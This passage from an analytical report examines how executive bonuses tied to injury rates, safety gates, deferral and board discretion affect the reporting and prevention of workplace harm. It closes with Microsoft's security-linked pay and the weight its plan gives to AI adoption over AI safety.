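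*Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a larger study that linked individual cases across records in six states and found bigger gaps. The government's national injury survey, which relies on employers' records, missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept people off work. State compensation systems missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither.

More recent figures from Michigan cover injuries that required a hospital stay. Employers must notify OSHA of these within 24 hours, separately from keeping the log. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* combined employers' notifications with hospital reports for 2016 to 2018 and found 2,887 workers hospitalized for job injuries. Employers had notified OSHA of 1,260 of them, or 44%.

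Even 44% is probably too high, because the total leaves out workers whom neither employers nor hospitals reported. A better check uses just the 2,238 workers whom the hospitals reported. Employers had notified OSHA of 611 of them, or 27%. Some of the rest may still have been on their employers' logs, and some employers may not have known they had to notify OSHA. But companies that fail to report hospital stays can more easily fail to report minor injuries, such as sprained wrists.

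*Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries at Longtime Low, 2026 BLS Report Reveals* (Mehta, 2026) gives the official national rate for 2024 as 2.3 nonfatal cases per 100 workers in private industry, the lowest in 20 years. The fall may well be real, but the figure comes from the same national survey of employers, so these gaps could affect it too.

Underreporting also makes comparisons between companies risky. GAO found four studies of how a workplace's attitude to safety affects the reporting of injuries or accidents. In three, workers were more likely to report where managers encouraged open discussion and gave safety a high priority, though two of the three shared an author and most of the samples were not random. Suppose a company with such managers has 100 injuries and logs 80, while a more dangerous competitor of the same size has 120 and logs 60. The competitor's recorded rate is 25% lower, so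 its executives would earn the larger safety bonus.

### Do rewards for low counts keep workers quiet?

Some employers reward their workers directly for a low injury count. A crew may get a bonus or a free meal after a month without injuries, or anyone who hasn't reported an injury may enter a prize drawing. GAO calls these rate-based programs. Behavior-based programs instead reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. GAO estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers had a rate-based program in 2010 and 14% had a behavior-based one. Among manufacturers with at least 250 workers, 45% had a rate-based program.

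In the best-known case, a contractor rebuilding the San Francisco Bay Bridge offered employees up to $1,500 if they reported no recordable injuries. According to OSHA, California's state auditor concluded in 2006 that the program had probably caused significant underreporting. When a whole crew's bonus depends on having no injuries, a worker who reports one loses the bonus for everyone else too. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed said this kind of peer pressure makes underreporting more likely.

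Systematic research supports this view less than one might expect. GAO found only two studies of how incentive programs affect injury reports, and neither found an effect. One studied behavior-based rewards, so only the other, a survey of nurses in two states, tested the kind of program that worries the experts. That survey relied on nurses' impressions of how often colleagues reported injuries, which may be inaccurate. One survey in Kyung and colleagues' review, of 1,020 carpenters' apprentices, even found more reporting where employers rewarded workers for having no injuries.

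The evidence on punishment is stronger. The same apprentices were less likely to report injuries where employers disciplined injured workers. In OSHA's audits, about half the workers at sites with such policies said the policies discouraged reporting. A study of a large retail chain found that injury claims fell substantially once the company began testing workers for drugs after every accident. The researchers thought at least part of the fall came from workers' reluctance to report, and GAO notes that the effect seemed to involve minor injuries that are easy to hide.

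Discipline and drug tests are also much more common than rewards. GAO estimated that almost 70% of manufacturers disciplined workers for unsafe behavior and 56% tested for drugs or alcohol after an incident. Not all such policies discourage reports, since many employers discipline people for breaking a safety rule whether or not anyone gets hurt. But a board that looks only for prize drawings could miss the policies whose effect on reporting is better documented.

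### Lowering the rate without preventing an injury

The rules on which injuries count leave room for judgment, but some managers go further and falsify records. In November 2012 a federal jury convicted a former safety manager at Stone & Webster Construction of eight counts of fraud. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reported that the manager had falsified injury records at three nuclear plants to collect more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses, which depended partly on injury rates. The manager classified broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias as unrelated to work or too minor to record. SHRM's account does not say who received the money.

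A company can also legally influence which injuries it has to record. A cut closed with adhesive strips counts as first aid, but one closed with stitches goes on the log. Often either treatment would be reasonable, so a manager can lower the TRIR a little, without misreporting any injuries, by sending workers to a clinic that knows the company's preferences.

An injured worker who returns the next day on light duty, such as a desk job, still counts towards TRIR, which includes cases of restricted work, but not towards a lost-time injury rate, which covers only injuries that keep people off work. Boards that replace TRIR with a lost-time rate to focus on more serious harm therefore let managers improve the score by putting injured workers on light duty. An early return can also be good for the worker, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is helping someone recover or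 protecting its figures.

Measures based on judgment have the same weakness. For the severity rate in Transocean's 2010 bonus, the manager responsible for the rig or site assigned the points for each incident, and the company reviewed them. Managers were in effect scoring their own performance, though nothing in the company's filings suggests that they abused this.

Moving dangerous work to a contractor can have a much larger effect. Suppose a company has 2,000 full-time employees and 10 recordable cases a year, for a TRIR of 0.50. Two hundred of those employees do the most dangerous work and account for four of the cases. If the company hires a contractor for that work and counts only its own staff, its TRIR falls to 0.33, although the same number of people get hurt.

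The transfer may also make injuries harder to find. GAO's survey suggests that contractors have their own reason to keep counts low, because customers often ask for their injury rate before signing a contract. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose customers had asked for their injury rate had a rate-based reward program, compared with 13% of the others.

A board can also make a good score likely by setting an easy target. Under Massey's 2009 plan, the chief executive earned the maximum for safety if the injury rate fell by just 2%. With about 180 injuries a year and no change in the danger, luck alone would produce a fall at least that large about two years in five, even if every injury were reported.

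### What US regulators allow

American law has long prohibited employers from punishing workers for reporting an injury. OSHA's view of rewards for low injury counts has changed twice since 2012.

In the March 2012 memo *Employer Safety Incentive and Disincentive Policies and Practices*, Fairfax (2012) told OSHA's inspectors and investigators that a prize drawing or team bonus for having no injuries could amount to unlawful discrimination, depending largely on whether the reward was large enough to dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. Fairfax also warned that the risk of discrimination may increase when managers' or supervisors' bonuses depend on lower reported injury rates. Morgan Lewis' *OSHA Strengthens DOL's Whistleblower Protection Program* quotes David Michaels, then head of OSHA, as strongly disapproving of programs that give managers "large bonuses for driving down their injury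 rates".

OSHA had more power over companies that wanted to be in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt workplaces with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. In 2011 it barred participants from using rate-based rewards. SHRM reported that dozens of companies dropped such rewards to stay in, and that OSHA expelled one that refused. An OSHA official said the agency had asked employers who objected to the 2012 memo for evidence that rate-based rewards improve safety, and that none had provided any.

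The 2016 rule was stricter. OSHA explained that an employer breaks the rule by denying someone a bonus because that person reported an injury, whether or not the denial is part of an incentive program. Rewards for following safety rules or identifying hazards remained legal. Under the older law OSHA could act only if a worker complained within 30 days, but the new rule let it cite an employer without any complaint. OSHA could also require the employer to pay the bonus to everyone who had lost it. Eight industry groups sued, but in November 2016 a federal court in Texas refused to block the provisions, as Safety+Health's *Dec. 1 enforcement deadline for recordkeeping anti-retaliation provisions remains on track* reported.

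OSHA reversed much of this in October 2018 without changing the wording of the rule. The memo *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (Stille, 2018) said that employers may offer rate-based rewards, and may even withhold a bonus because of a reported injury, if they take adequate precautions so that workers feel free to report. A written promise not to retaliate may not be enough when the reward is substantial. Stille suggested adding rewards for spotting hazards, training on the right to report, and a way to measure whether workers are willing to report. Regional offices also have to consult OSHA's national enforcement staff before citing an employer over an incentive program. ISHN's *OSHA weakens workers' protections against retaliation for reporting injuries* argued that the memo made the rule harder to enforce.

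The 2018 position still applies. OSHA had Stille's 2018 memo on its website in August 2026, and on one of its sites it labels Fairfax's 2012 memo as an archived document that may no longer represent its policy. Stille's memo explicitly covers managers, and its examples of rate-based programs include judging them by their unit's lack of injuries. A chief executive's bonus that falls when injuries rise is further from the rule's purpose, because the cut takes nothing from the worker who reported the injury. The rule has no obvious application there unless someone lower down retaliates.

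### Whose pay the evidence concerns

Most of the evidence that pay can suppress injury reports comes from rewards for workers. Evidence about executives is much thinner.

| Evidence | Whose reward | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Bridge reconstruction | Workers | Auditor found that the bonus had probably caused significant underreporting |
| Survey of nurses in two states | Workers | No effect on reporting |
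| Survey of carpenters' apprentices | Workers | More reporting with rewards, less with discipline |
| Three nuclear plants | Not stated | Safety manager convicted of falsifying records to collect bonuses |
| OSHA's 2012 memo | Managers and supervisors | Warning based on the agency's own observations |
| Massey Energy, 2009 | Chief executive | Maximum payout on a rate the company later raised by 40%, with no proof of why |

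An executive's bonus could affect what a worker reports even if the executive never asks anyone to hide an injury. Suppose a board gives its chief executive a TRIR target. The chief executive puts the same measure into the division heads' bonuses, and they put it into the site managers' scorecards, as mining groups commonly do. One site manager responds by fixing a dangerous staircase. Another offers each crew a bonus for a month without injuries, or questions every injured worker about whether the injury really happened on the job. A worker at the second site who sprains a wrist then has a reason not to report it, without knowing anything about the chief executive's pay.

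GAO's survey offers some support for both halves of this account. Rate-based rewards were about three times as common at companies whose customers had asked for their injury rates, which suggests that pressure on a company can reach its workers. However, customers may ask mainly when the work is dangerous, and dangerous workplaces may adopt such rewards anyway. About a fifth of manufacturers with rate-based programs used them to reward individual supervisors, who can influence whether workers report injuries.

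A direct test would compare injury logs with medical records at companies that do and don't tie executives' pay to injury rates. Without such a test, the claim that executives' bonuses suppress injury reports is an inference from evidence on workers' rewards, a few scandals and inspectors' experience. The inference is reasonable because the incentive is similar and a chief executive has far more money at stake than a worker hoping for a $1,500 bonus. But the chief executive is also much less involved in keeping the log, and some of the people in between may record injuries anyway.

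## Designs compared: weights, gates, deferral and board discretion

A board that no longer trusts its injury rate must decide what to pay for instead, over how many years, and who can override the result. The industrial companies made these choices differently, and economic theory helps explain why some choices worked badly.

### Paying for one task when the job has two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sought to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. One of its examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests did not cover.

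In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees a result that mixes effort with luck, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus in proportion to the result. If the employer can measure one task and not the other, the best bonus rate for the measured task is:

best bonus rate = (B₁ − s × B₂) ÷ (1 + r × v × k)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of another hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and s is the time each extra hour on the measured task takes from the unmeasured one. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, v is how much luck affects the measure, and k is how far the bonus rate has to rise to get one more hour of work. So the bonus should be smaller when the unmeasured task is valuable, the two tasks compete for the worker's time, or luck strongly affects the measure.

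Suppose a hypothetical site manager is responsible for preventing ordinary injuries and for process safety, but only injury prevention is measured, through the injury rate. With no bonus, the manager spends 10 hours a week on each. An hour spent on injury prevention is worth $600 to the company, and an hour on process safety is worth $1,800. Every $300 of bonus per hour adds four hours to injury prevention and takes two from process safety.

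| Bonus per hour of injury prevention | Hours on injuries | Hours on process safety | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 | $24,000 |
| $300 | 14 | 8 | $22,800 |
| $600 | 18 | 6 | $21,600 |

The manager works longer hours for the bonus, and the injury rate improves, but the company is worse off even before it pays the bonus. The formula gives a best bonus rate of $600 − 0.5 × $1,800, or −$300, which would mean charging managers for preventing injuries. No company would do that, so the best bonus here is zero. If an hour on either task were worth $600, the best rate would be $300, half the value of the work it rewards. Accounting for luck would lower that rate.

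The result holds only if the tasks compete for the manager's effort. If they help each other, for instance because a manager looking for trip hazards also notices leaks, a bonus for one increases effort on both. The result also depends on the manager doing some process safety work without a bonus, as most people presumably would.

Executives are also measured on profit, and usually rewarded most for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a neglected task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. Maslen and Hopkins favor the first approach where companies keep their financial bonuses. They argue that if profit earns a bonus, preventing major accidents should earn one too.

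The second approach is easier to apply below the top level of management. Under the model, a company would put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong incentives only in the first. Hopkins (2020), in *Addressing the Organisational Weaknesses that Contribute to Disaster*, makes a similar proposal for mines. People whose main work is controlling risk would earn a fixed salary, or a bonus based on how well they do that work, and nothing for production, profit or lower costs. At Vale, an independent report after the Brumadinho dam failure found that the bonuses of the staff overseeing dam safety depended almost entirely on financial targets. A chief executive's job can't be divided this way, so the board has to balance the incentives within one pay package.

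### A weight or a gate

A weight ties part of executives' pay to safety every year, including years without a serious accident, but good results on other measures can make up for poor safety, and the weight is often small. According to EHS Daily Advisor, a 2015 Bloomberg analysis found that, on average, 12% of executive pay at mining and energy companies depended on environmental, health and safety measures. Under BP's 2014 plan, a director could have earned 140% of target with no points for safety.

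A gate prevents that trade, but only for the part of the bonus it covers. PG&E's two gates each cover a single measure, so the chief executive lost 10 of a possible 200 points after two deaths in 2025. The wording of the trigger matters as much, because it can exclude contractors or joint ventures such as Samarco. A gate also makes a single event very expensive for executives, so they are more tempted to argue that it doesn't count.

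Even a gate on the whole bonus may be too weak to deter executives from risking a rare accident. Suppose the oil company chief executive described earlier, with a $1.5 million target bonus and a 20% safety weight, could add $150,000 to the profit part of the bonus by postponing maintenance, but doing so would raise the chance of a fatal explosion that year by five percentage points.

| What the executive loses after an explosion | Amount at stake | Expected cost of postponing maintenance |
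|---|---|---|
| The safety part of the bonus | $300,000 | $15,000 |
| The whole bonus | $1.5 million | $75,000 |
| Four years of deferred bonuses, 60% of each | $3.6 million | $180,000 |

Only the last penalty exceeds the $150,000 gain. The figures exclude the executive's conscience, the risk of prosecution and the fall in the value of the executive's shares, any of which would deter many people. But the threat of losing one year's bonus is too weak by itself to deter an executive from taking a small risk of disaster.

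### Counts of harm or measures of precaution

Counts of harm measure what everyone wants to avoid, but they are distorted by luck and underreporting, and they provide almost no information about the risk of rare accidents. Measures of precaution can provide more. For example, a bonus based on unanswered requests for rock dust at the Upper Big Branch mine could have reduced managers' pay while there was still time to act.

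Precautions are easier to control, so they are also easier to turn into a reliable source of income, as PG&E's near-maximum scores for them in 2025 suggest. A manager can do an inspection badly, or do the easy ones first. A board can reward only the precautions it has thought of. Boeing's factory measures, for instance, leave out design.

Hopkins would avoid numbers altogether for staff whose main job is production. In his view, a bonus based on injury rates mostly suppresses reporting, and people end up managing the metric instead of the risk. He would have employees make the case for their own contribution to safety at the annual review, and a supervisor judge it. He would also give periodic prizes for the most helpful hazard reports at each site, which avoids paying for trivial ones.

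This seems sensible for an engineer whose supervisor sees the work, but it is riskier for a chief executive, who answers to part-time directors who rely heavily on what management tells them. In their chapter on rare catastrophes, Hopkins and Maslen do include indicators of how well a company manages catastrophic risk among the bases for rewards. They also include deferred bonuses, rewards for reporting, and attention to what each senior manager does that affects major hazards.

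Safety bonuses can include people who work far from the machinery. Irwin and Colton's *Should health and safety performance be incentivised by a bonus?* (2021) describes a company that added safety to the bonuses of its finance and commercial managers. The managers began to take a close interest in safety, and a participant said that colleagues believed them because finance "controls the purse strings". This is one company's account of itself, but it fits the theory, because these managers decide on the spending that competes with profit.

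### One year or several

Reputability's *De-risking Bonuses* (2015) points out that long-term risks can build up for decades, while even a typical long-term award ends within a few years. The firm, which advised companies on reputational risk, had analyzed 36 accidents and corporate crises and estimated how long the root causes had existed before the harm emerged.

| Time from root cause to harm | Share of cases |
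|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | 45% |
| 3 to 8 years | 30% |
| More than 8 years | 25% |

At both Texas City and Boeing, in the case of the 737 MAX, an executive whose bonus was deferred for three or four years could have received it before the accident. However, the dates are estimates, and the cases are famous disasters, which may have had unusually long histories.

#### The rules for bankers

Banks have gone further with deferral than any industrial company. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bonuses rewarded short-term profits on loans and trades that later went bad. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, then issued principles for bankers' pay, which Britain adopted partly through EU law. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP16/24* (2024), a consultation paper from the British bank regulator, describes the rules. They apply to "material risk takers",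 the employees whose decisions can endanger the bank. The bank must pay part of their bonus in shares or similar instruments, and must defer part so that it can apply malus or clawback if misconduct or poor risk management comes to light.

Until 2025 the best-paid senior managers waited up to seven years for their deferred bonus, plus up to a year before they could sell the shares. The regulator's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered. Banks must now defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, so they must defer £468,000 of a £1 million bonus, down from £600,000. A bank must also freeze the deferred pay of anyone under investigation, even if the investigation outlasts the four years.

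The regulator defended the shorter wait with its own analysis, which found that banks had discovered 70% of bad outcomes within four years of the decision, but fewer than half within three. More than a fifth were therefore discovered in the fourth year. The other 30% surfaced after a four-year wait would have ended, when the bank has to rely on clawback or on any later bonuses it still holds.

Senior bankers can also now receive part of their deferred bonus each year from the first year, whereas some previously had to wait until the third, according to the regulator's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). If the oil company in the example paid its deferred bonuses in four equal yearly parts, the amount at stake would fall from $3.6 million to $2.25 million. The expected cost of postponing maintenance would fall from $180,000 to about $113,000, which on its own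 would no longer outweigh the $150,000 gain.

#### Did bankers take less risk?

The most direct evidence is moderately favorable. *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) studied Britain's 2010 pay code for banks. After 2010, systemic risk, the danger that one company's trouble spreads through the financial system, rose less at banks than at other companies. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out. Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* adds that British and EU pay rules generally reduced risky investing, as measured by volatility and borrowing.

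*Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, a Bank of England working paper, cites a 2020 study by Cerasi and colleagues, which found that bank chief executives' pay became more sensitive to risk after the international principles appeared in 2009. This finding does not show whether the executives' behavior changed.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of deferral, because the British code changed several aspects of pay at once and regulators were tightening other rules for banks in the same years. Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, in *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking*, tried to separate the effects by simulation. In their simulation, deferral made no material difference to risk-taking at any bank, whereas a cap on bonuses reduced the volatility of earnings by up to 22% on average. Earnings volatility is a poor measure of the risk of a rare catastrophe, so the simulation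 doesn't show whether deferral would make a refinery manager more careful.

From 2014 the EU capped a banker's bonus at the amount of fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval. British regulators had opposed the cap because they expected banks to raise salaries instead, which no one can claw back, and they abolished it in 2023. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) finds no empirical evidence that pay restrictions are necessary or sufficient to limit bank risk. But restrictions can have an effect without being sufficient, and Kleymenova and Tuna's result is at least some evidence of one.

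Longer deferral isn't always better. Executives value pay less if they have to wait for it, so a bank may have to offer more for the same effect. Research by PwC and the London School of Economics, reported in Institutional Investor's *Deferred bonuses may not reduce risk taking*, found that this discount casts doubt on deferral. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, uses a theoretical model to show that moderate deferral reliably improves risk management only if managers have good alternatives elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly information about their decisions arrives. Very strict requirements always backfire in the model.

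A company could apply Hoffmann and colleagues' point about information by setting its deferral period according to its hazards instead of copying the usual three years. If corrosion takes eight years to burst a pipe, a three-year deferral ends before there is anything to learn. A seven-year deferral mainly adds cost when most of the evidence about a decision arrives within two years, as it may for a trader.

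#### Malus, clawback and executives who leave

Malus is easier to use than clawback. To claw back a bonus, a company may have to sue a former executive who has paid tax on the money and spent some of it. A new employer may also cover the executive's loss, as Boeing did for its finance chief. But malus would not have helped BP, which had paid its 2009 bonuses in cash before the blowout.

In 2015, Goldman Sachs made top managers hold up to 75% of their bonuses in shares until they left. But they could sell all the shares on leaving, which, as Reputability notes, tempts them to leave before trouble emerges.

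Hopkins and Maslen designed a scheme that keeps part of every senior manager's bonus at risk even after the manager resigns or retires. The company pays this part into a trust fund, which invests in assets unconnected with the company. Each manager owns units in the fund and can cash them in only after a set period, which may run for years into retirement. If a defined catastrophe happens first, the fund compensates the company before it pays anyone else. Former executives would therefore have a reason to warn their successors about hazards they knew of.

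Reputability welcomed the idea but thought it would be hard to define a catastrophe, since a rogue trader can ruin an oil company just as a fire can. It also saw difficulty in deciding how much the fund owes when insurance covers the physical damage but the share price has collapsed. The design may also be unfair, because everyone's units lose value, including those of managers who had nothing to do with the accident or had argued for more maintenance. Irwin and Colton doubt that companies could make long withholding periods work.

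### Formula or discretion

With a formula, executives know in advance how much pay an accident will cost them, and nobody has to confront a colleague to apply it. People game it when they set the targets and write the definitions, as with Massey's easy injury target and BP's "underlying" profit.

Discretion lets boards adjust pay for events the pay formula doesn't cover, such as the Samarco disaster at BHP. But the outcome depends on the directors. Massey's pay committee raised pay after deaths, and Transocean's was inconsistent from year to year.

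British bank regulators found little evidence that banks had consistently cut the pay of accountable managers further up the management chain when something went wrong, according to JD Supra's *UK Regulators Propose Shake-up to Bank Remuneration Rules*. Since October 2025, a rule has required banks to consider such cuts. Some banks asked how serious an event has to be to justify a cut and what counts as a reasonable adjustment. The regulator declined to set a threshold so that banks could respond to circumstances.

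A company could combine a formula with discretion by letting the formula set a default cut and allowing the committee to depart from it only with published reasons. Transocean might then have found it harder to treat 2010 more leniently than 2009. The committee could still depart from the formula, but shareholders would see its reasons before they voted.

### The board alone or an outside reviewer

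Outside review is meant to help when directors are too close to the executives they pay. Its effect depends on what the reviewer can demand. Under California's yearly approval of pay plans, safety carried much less effective weight at Edison than at PG&E, where the CPUC had imposed a specific condition on long-term awards. When the SEC asked Transocean about its bonus, the company had to explain it, but the amount did not change.

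Most companies have no reviewer except their shareholders, who can judge only what the company discloses. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2023), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, argue that this makes ESG pay, including much safety pay, more useful to executives than to workers or neighbors. Of the 97 companies they examined, all among the largest in the US, slightly more than half used ESG measures in their chief executives' 2020 pay. Only 27% of those disclosed the weight, which was mostly between 1.5% and 3% of pay.

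Their first objection comes from the multitask model. A plan can cover only a few interests of a few groups, so it draws executives' attention away from the rest, and adding measures doesn't help if the omitted interests are hard to measure. They cite a field experiment in Chinese factories whose results fit the theory. They also note that executives can meet a goal without doing good, for example by selling a polluting plant to a buyer who keeps supplying the company.

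Their second objection, which they consider fatal, is that outsiders can't tell whether the executives earned the money. They applied three tests to each company:

1. Does it state a clear, objective goal?
2. Does it publish the result?
3. Does it give enough context, such as earlier results, to show whether the goal was difficult?

Only the electricity supplier Exelon passed all three, for its measures of power outages. Duke Energy came close on safety. It published a target of 0.37 injuries per 100 employees and a result of 0.33, and explained that the target matched the best tenth of its peers. But it didn't give its earlier injury rate, so readers couldn't tell whether the target required any improvement. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that vague goals like these let executives collect more pay with little risk, and that even people who care about workers and the environment should oppose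 their spread.

The pay consultant Ira Kay replied that boards include such goals because investors ask for them and because a company's survival depends on its treatment of others, according to the Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans*. Kay and colleagues also found that executives met ESG goals slightly less often than financial ones, so replacing some financial goals with ESG goals would reduce bonuses. Bebchuk and Tallarita answer that the new goals may make a larger maximum bonus look acceptable. Contrary to Kay's finding, WTW found ESG goals easier to meet than financial ones, as did Badawi and Bartlett.

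*Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review, offers another reply, citing the finding by Cohen and colleagues that emissions fall after companies link pay to climate goals. Bebchuk and Tallarita had objected that, in an earlier version of that study, the effect was statistically significant only in Europe and might not have been caused by the pay. Two other studies found that companies whose boards are more independent are more likely to use ESG measures, which fits poorly with the claim that executives impose them on weak boards. Bebchuk and Tallarita suggest that such companies may care more about how their pay looks to shareholders.

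Their argument is strongest against unquantified goals such as "culture" or "inclusion", and weaker against safety goals. In their tables, five of the 11 companies with a measure of employees' health or safety published a result for at least one ESG measure, compared with only four of the other 41 or so. BP's 2014 scorecard would pass the first two tests, and earlier reports supply much of the context for the third. Boeing's 2025 plan would fail the first because it combined safety with "execution".

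### Which design helps with which failure

The ratings below are judgments based on the cases and studies above. "Late harm" is harm that appears years after the decision that caused it.

| Design | Luck | Hidden injuries | Profit outweighing safety | Late harm | Events the plan didn't foresee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on an injury rate | Worse | Worse | Small help | No help | No help | Transocean, 2010 |
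| Weight on precautions | Helps | Helps | Small help | Helps | No help | PG&E, 2025 |
| Gate for deaths | Worse | Little effect, since deaths are hard to hide | Helps if it covers the whole bonus | No help | No help | PG&E, 2025 |
| Deferral with malus | Little effect | Allows more time to find them | Helps if the sums are large | Helps until the company pays | Helps if the committee acts | BP, from 2010 |
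| Committee's discretion | Helps | No help | Helps if the committee acts | No help once the company has paid | Helps if the committee acts | BHP, 2016 |
| Outside review | No help | Helps if the reviewer checks the records | Depends on the weight it requires | Helps if it requires deferral | Little help | California utilities |

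## What executives at Microsoft and AI developers are paid for now

Few people at a software company do dangerous work, so an injury rate would be a poor measure of the harm the company can cause. The closest thing to a safety bonus in the technology industry is at Microsoft, where part of executives' pay depends on protecting the company and its customers from hackers. Cybersecurity covers only some of the dangers of AI, but it poses a familiar problem for a pay plan because serious failures are rare and can stay hidden for years.

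In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The company then announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. Microsoft's board cut it to $5.2 million, about half the amount under the bonus formula. His total pay was still $79 million, according to Windows Central.

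### How Microsoft scored security

The first full year of the new plan was fiscal 2025, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) reports a 10% weight for security in Nadella's annual bonus. The committee made room for it by merging two older categories, one for products and one for customers. The financial measures kept their 70% weight, so security's 10% came from other non-financial goals.

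Nadella had a salary of $2.5 million, a target bonus of $7.5 million and a long-term award with a target value of $50 million. The table shows how much of the bonus and the award depended on each measure.

| Measure | Part of pay | Amount at target | Score for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of Azure and other cloud services | Long-term award | $17.5 million | 86% |
| Growth of other Microsoft cloud revenue | Long-term award | $17.5 million | 106% |
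| Growth of consumer services revenue | Long-term award | $7.5 million | 141% |
| Growth of Xbox content and services revenue | Long-term award | $7.5 million | 103% |
| Revenue and operating income | Bonus | $5.25 million | 117% |
| Products, customers and stakeholders | Bonus | $750,000 | 160% |
| Culture | Bonus | $750,000 | 155% |
| Security | Bonus | $750,000 | 140% |

The effective weight of security was therefore:

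$750,000 ÷ ($2.5 million + $7.5 million + $50 million) = 1.25%

That is less than half the figure for Transocean's chief executive in 2010. Ten times as much of Nadella's target pay depended on revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's video game business.

The score of 140% raised the $750,000 to $1.05 million, about 1% of the $96.5 million that Windows Central reports as his total pay for the year. If he had scored zero on security, his bonus would have fallen from $9.56 million to $8.51 million, still 13% above target. The board's cut in 2024 cost him roughly $5 million, about seven times the $750,000 he could lose by scoring zero instead of 100% on security.

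The independent directors scored security at 140% on a scale from 0 to 200%, without a published target. They credited Nadella with devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the Secure Future Initiative. They also cited "quantifiable progress" on all six parts of the initiative but gave no figures. Their other reasons included a cybersecurity program with European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals in the US. Most of these are efforts rather than results, and a reader can't tell from them why the score was 140% rather than 90%.

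There are good reasons to judge security instead of counting breaches. A company may not know that someone has broken in, and one that searches harder will find more intrusions and flaws. A bonus for low counts would give executives a reason to search less, just as a bonus for few injuries can discourage workers from reporting them. But Microsoft could have published some measures of precaution, such as how quickly it fixes serious flaws. As it stands, the security score would fail the first of Bebchuk and Tallarita's three tests, which requires a clear and objective goal.

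The people who supplied the evidence for Nadella's score also had an interest in it. The directors considered Nadella's evaluation of his own and the company's performance, and the views of Microsoft's senior executives, who work for him. The three categories of his bonus scored by judgment averaged 152% of target, compared with 117% for the financial part. WTW found a similar gap across North American companies.

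Microsoft's plan also covers the finance and marketing chiefs, whose budgets and promises to customers can affect security. Half of their bonus depended on the judged categories. The proxy statement does not give the weight of each category for them, but if the three counted equally, as they did for Nadella, security made up about 17% of the bonus. For Amy Hood, the finance chief, that would be about 1.8% of target pay. Three of the four other executives received the same overall score for the judged part, 156.67%, even though the plan is supposed to assess each person's contribution.

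### Growth in the long-term award

Most of Nadella's pay comes from performance shares, and neither security nor any other kind of safety counts toward them. Microsoft scores revenue growth every year, averages the scores over three years and multiplies the average by 75% to 150%, depending on shareholder return.

Azure, the largest single product line in the award, rents out computing power, including the capacity customers use to run AI models. Azure and related services grew by 34.6% in fiscal 2025, below the target of 36.8%, so the measure paid only 86%. The published scale implies that one more percentage point of growth would have added about $1.2 million to Nadella's awards (before the modifier and at the share prices used to grant them), more than he earned for a whole year of security work.

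Microsoft's award for fiscal 2023 to 2025 covers both the 2023 intrusion and the review that blamed the company for it. Over those three years, Microsoft's shareholder return ranked in the top fifth of the S&P 500, and the modifier reached its maximum of 150%. This raised the payout from 108% to 162% of target, adding about $27 million at the original share price. Microsoft could argue, much as Edison did about wildfires, that the growth measures and the share price already reward security because customers leave a cloud provider they don't trust. Microsoft may have lost some customers over the intrusion, but any loss was too small to reduce the modifier.

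Executives are also unlikely to have to return pay after a security failure. Microsoft's clawback policy applies to misconduct and to corrections of its financial statements. Unlike Boeing's, it does not list safety as a reason to recover pay.

### What the bonus rewards in AI

AI appears throughout Microsoft's explanation of its 2025 bonuses, mostly as something to build and sell. Nadella scored highest in the products category, where Microsoft credited him with adding more than two gigawatts of data center capacity. Microsoft also cited 100 million monthly users of the Copilot apps, its AI assistants, and 70,000 customers for Azure AI Foundry, its service for building AI applications. The head of the commercial business earned credit for AI adoption, and the marketing chief for the launch of a Copilot app.

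Microsoft also mentions the responsible use of AI but gives it no separate weight. The culture category lists Nadella's "promotion of responsible AI innovation and diffusion" alongside recycled hardware, clean water and donations to schools. Brad Smith, the company's president, received credit for supporting responsible AI practices. Promoting the spread of AI is closer to a sales goal than a safety goal, and neither statement includes a number. An executive could therefore earn something for working on the safety of Microsoft's AI products, but shareholders could not tell how much.

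One practical reason for the imbalance is that a company can count Copilot users every day, but there is no agreed count of the harm an AI model has caused or might cause. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that a bonus that rewards adoption more than safety will draw effort away from safety wherever the two compete for staff or time.

### Nadella's pay for 2026

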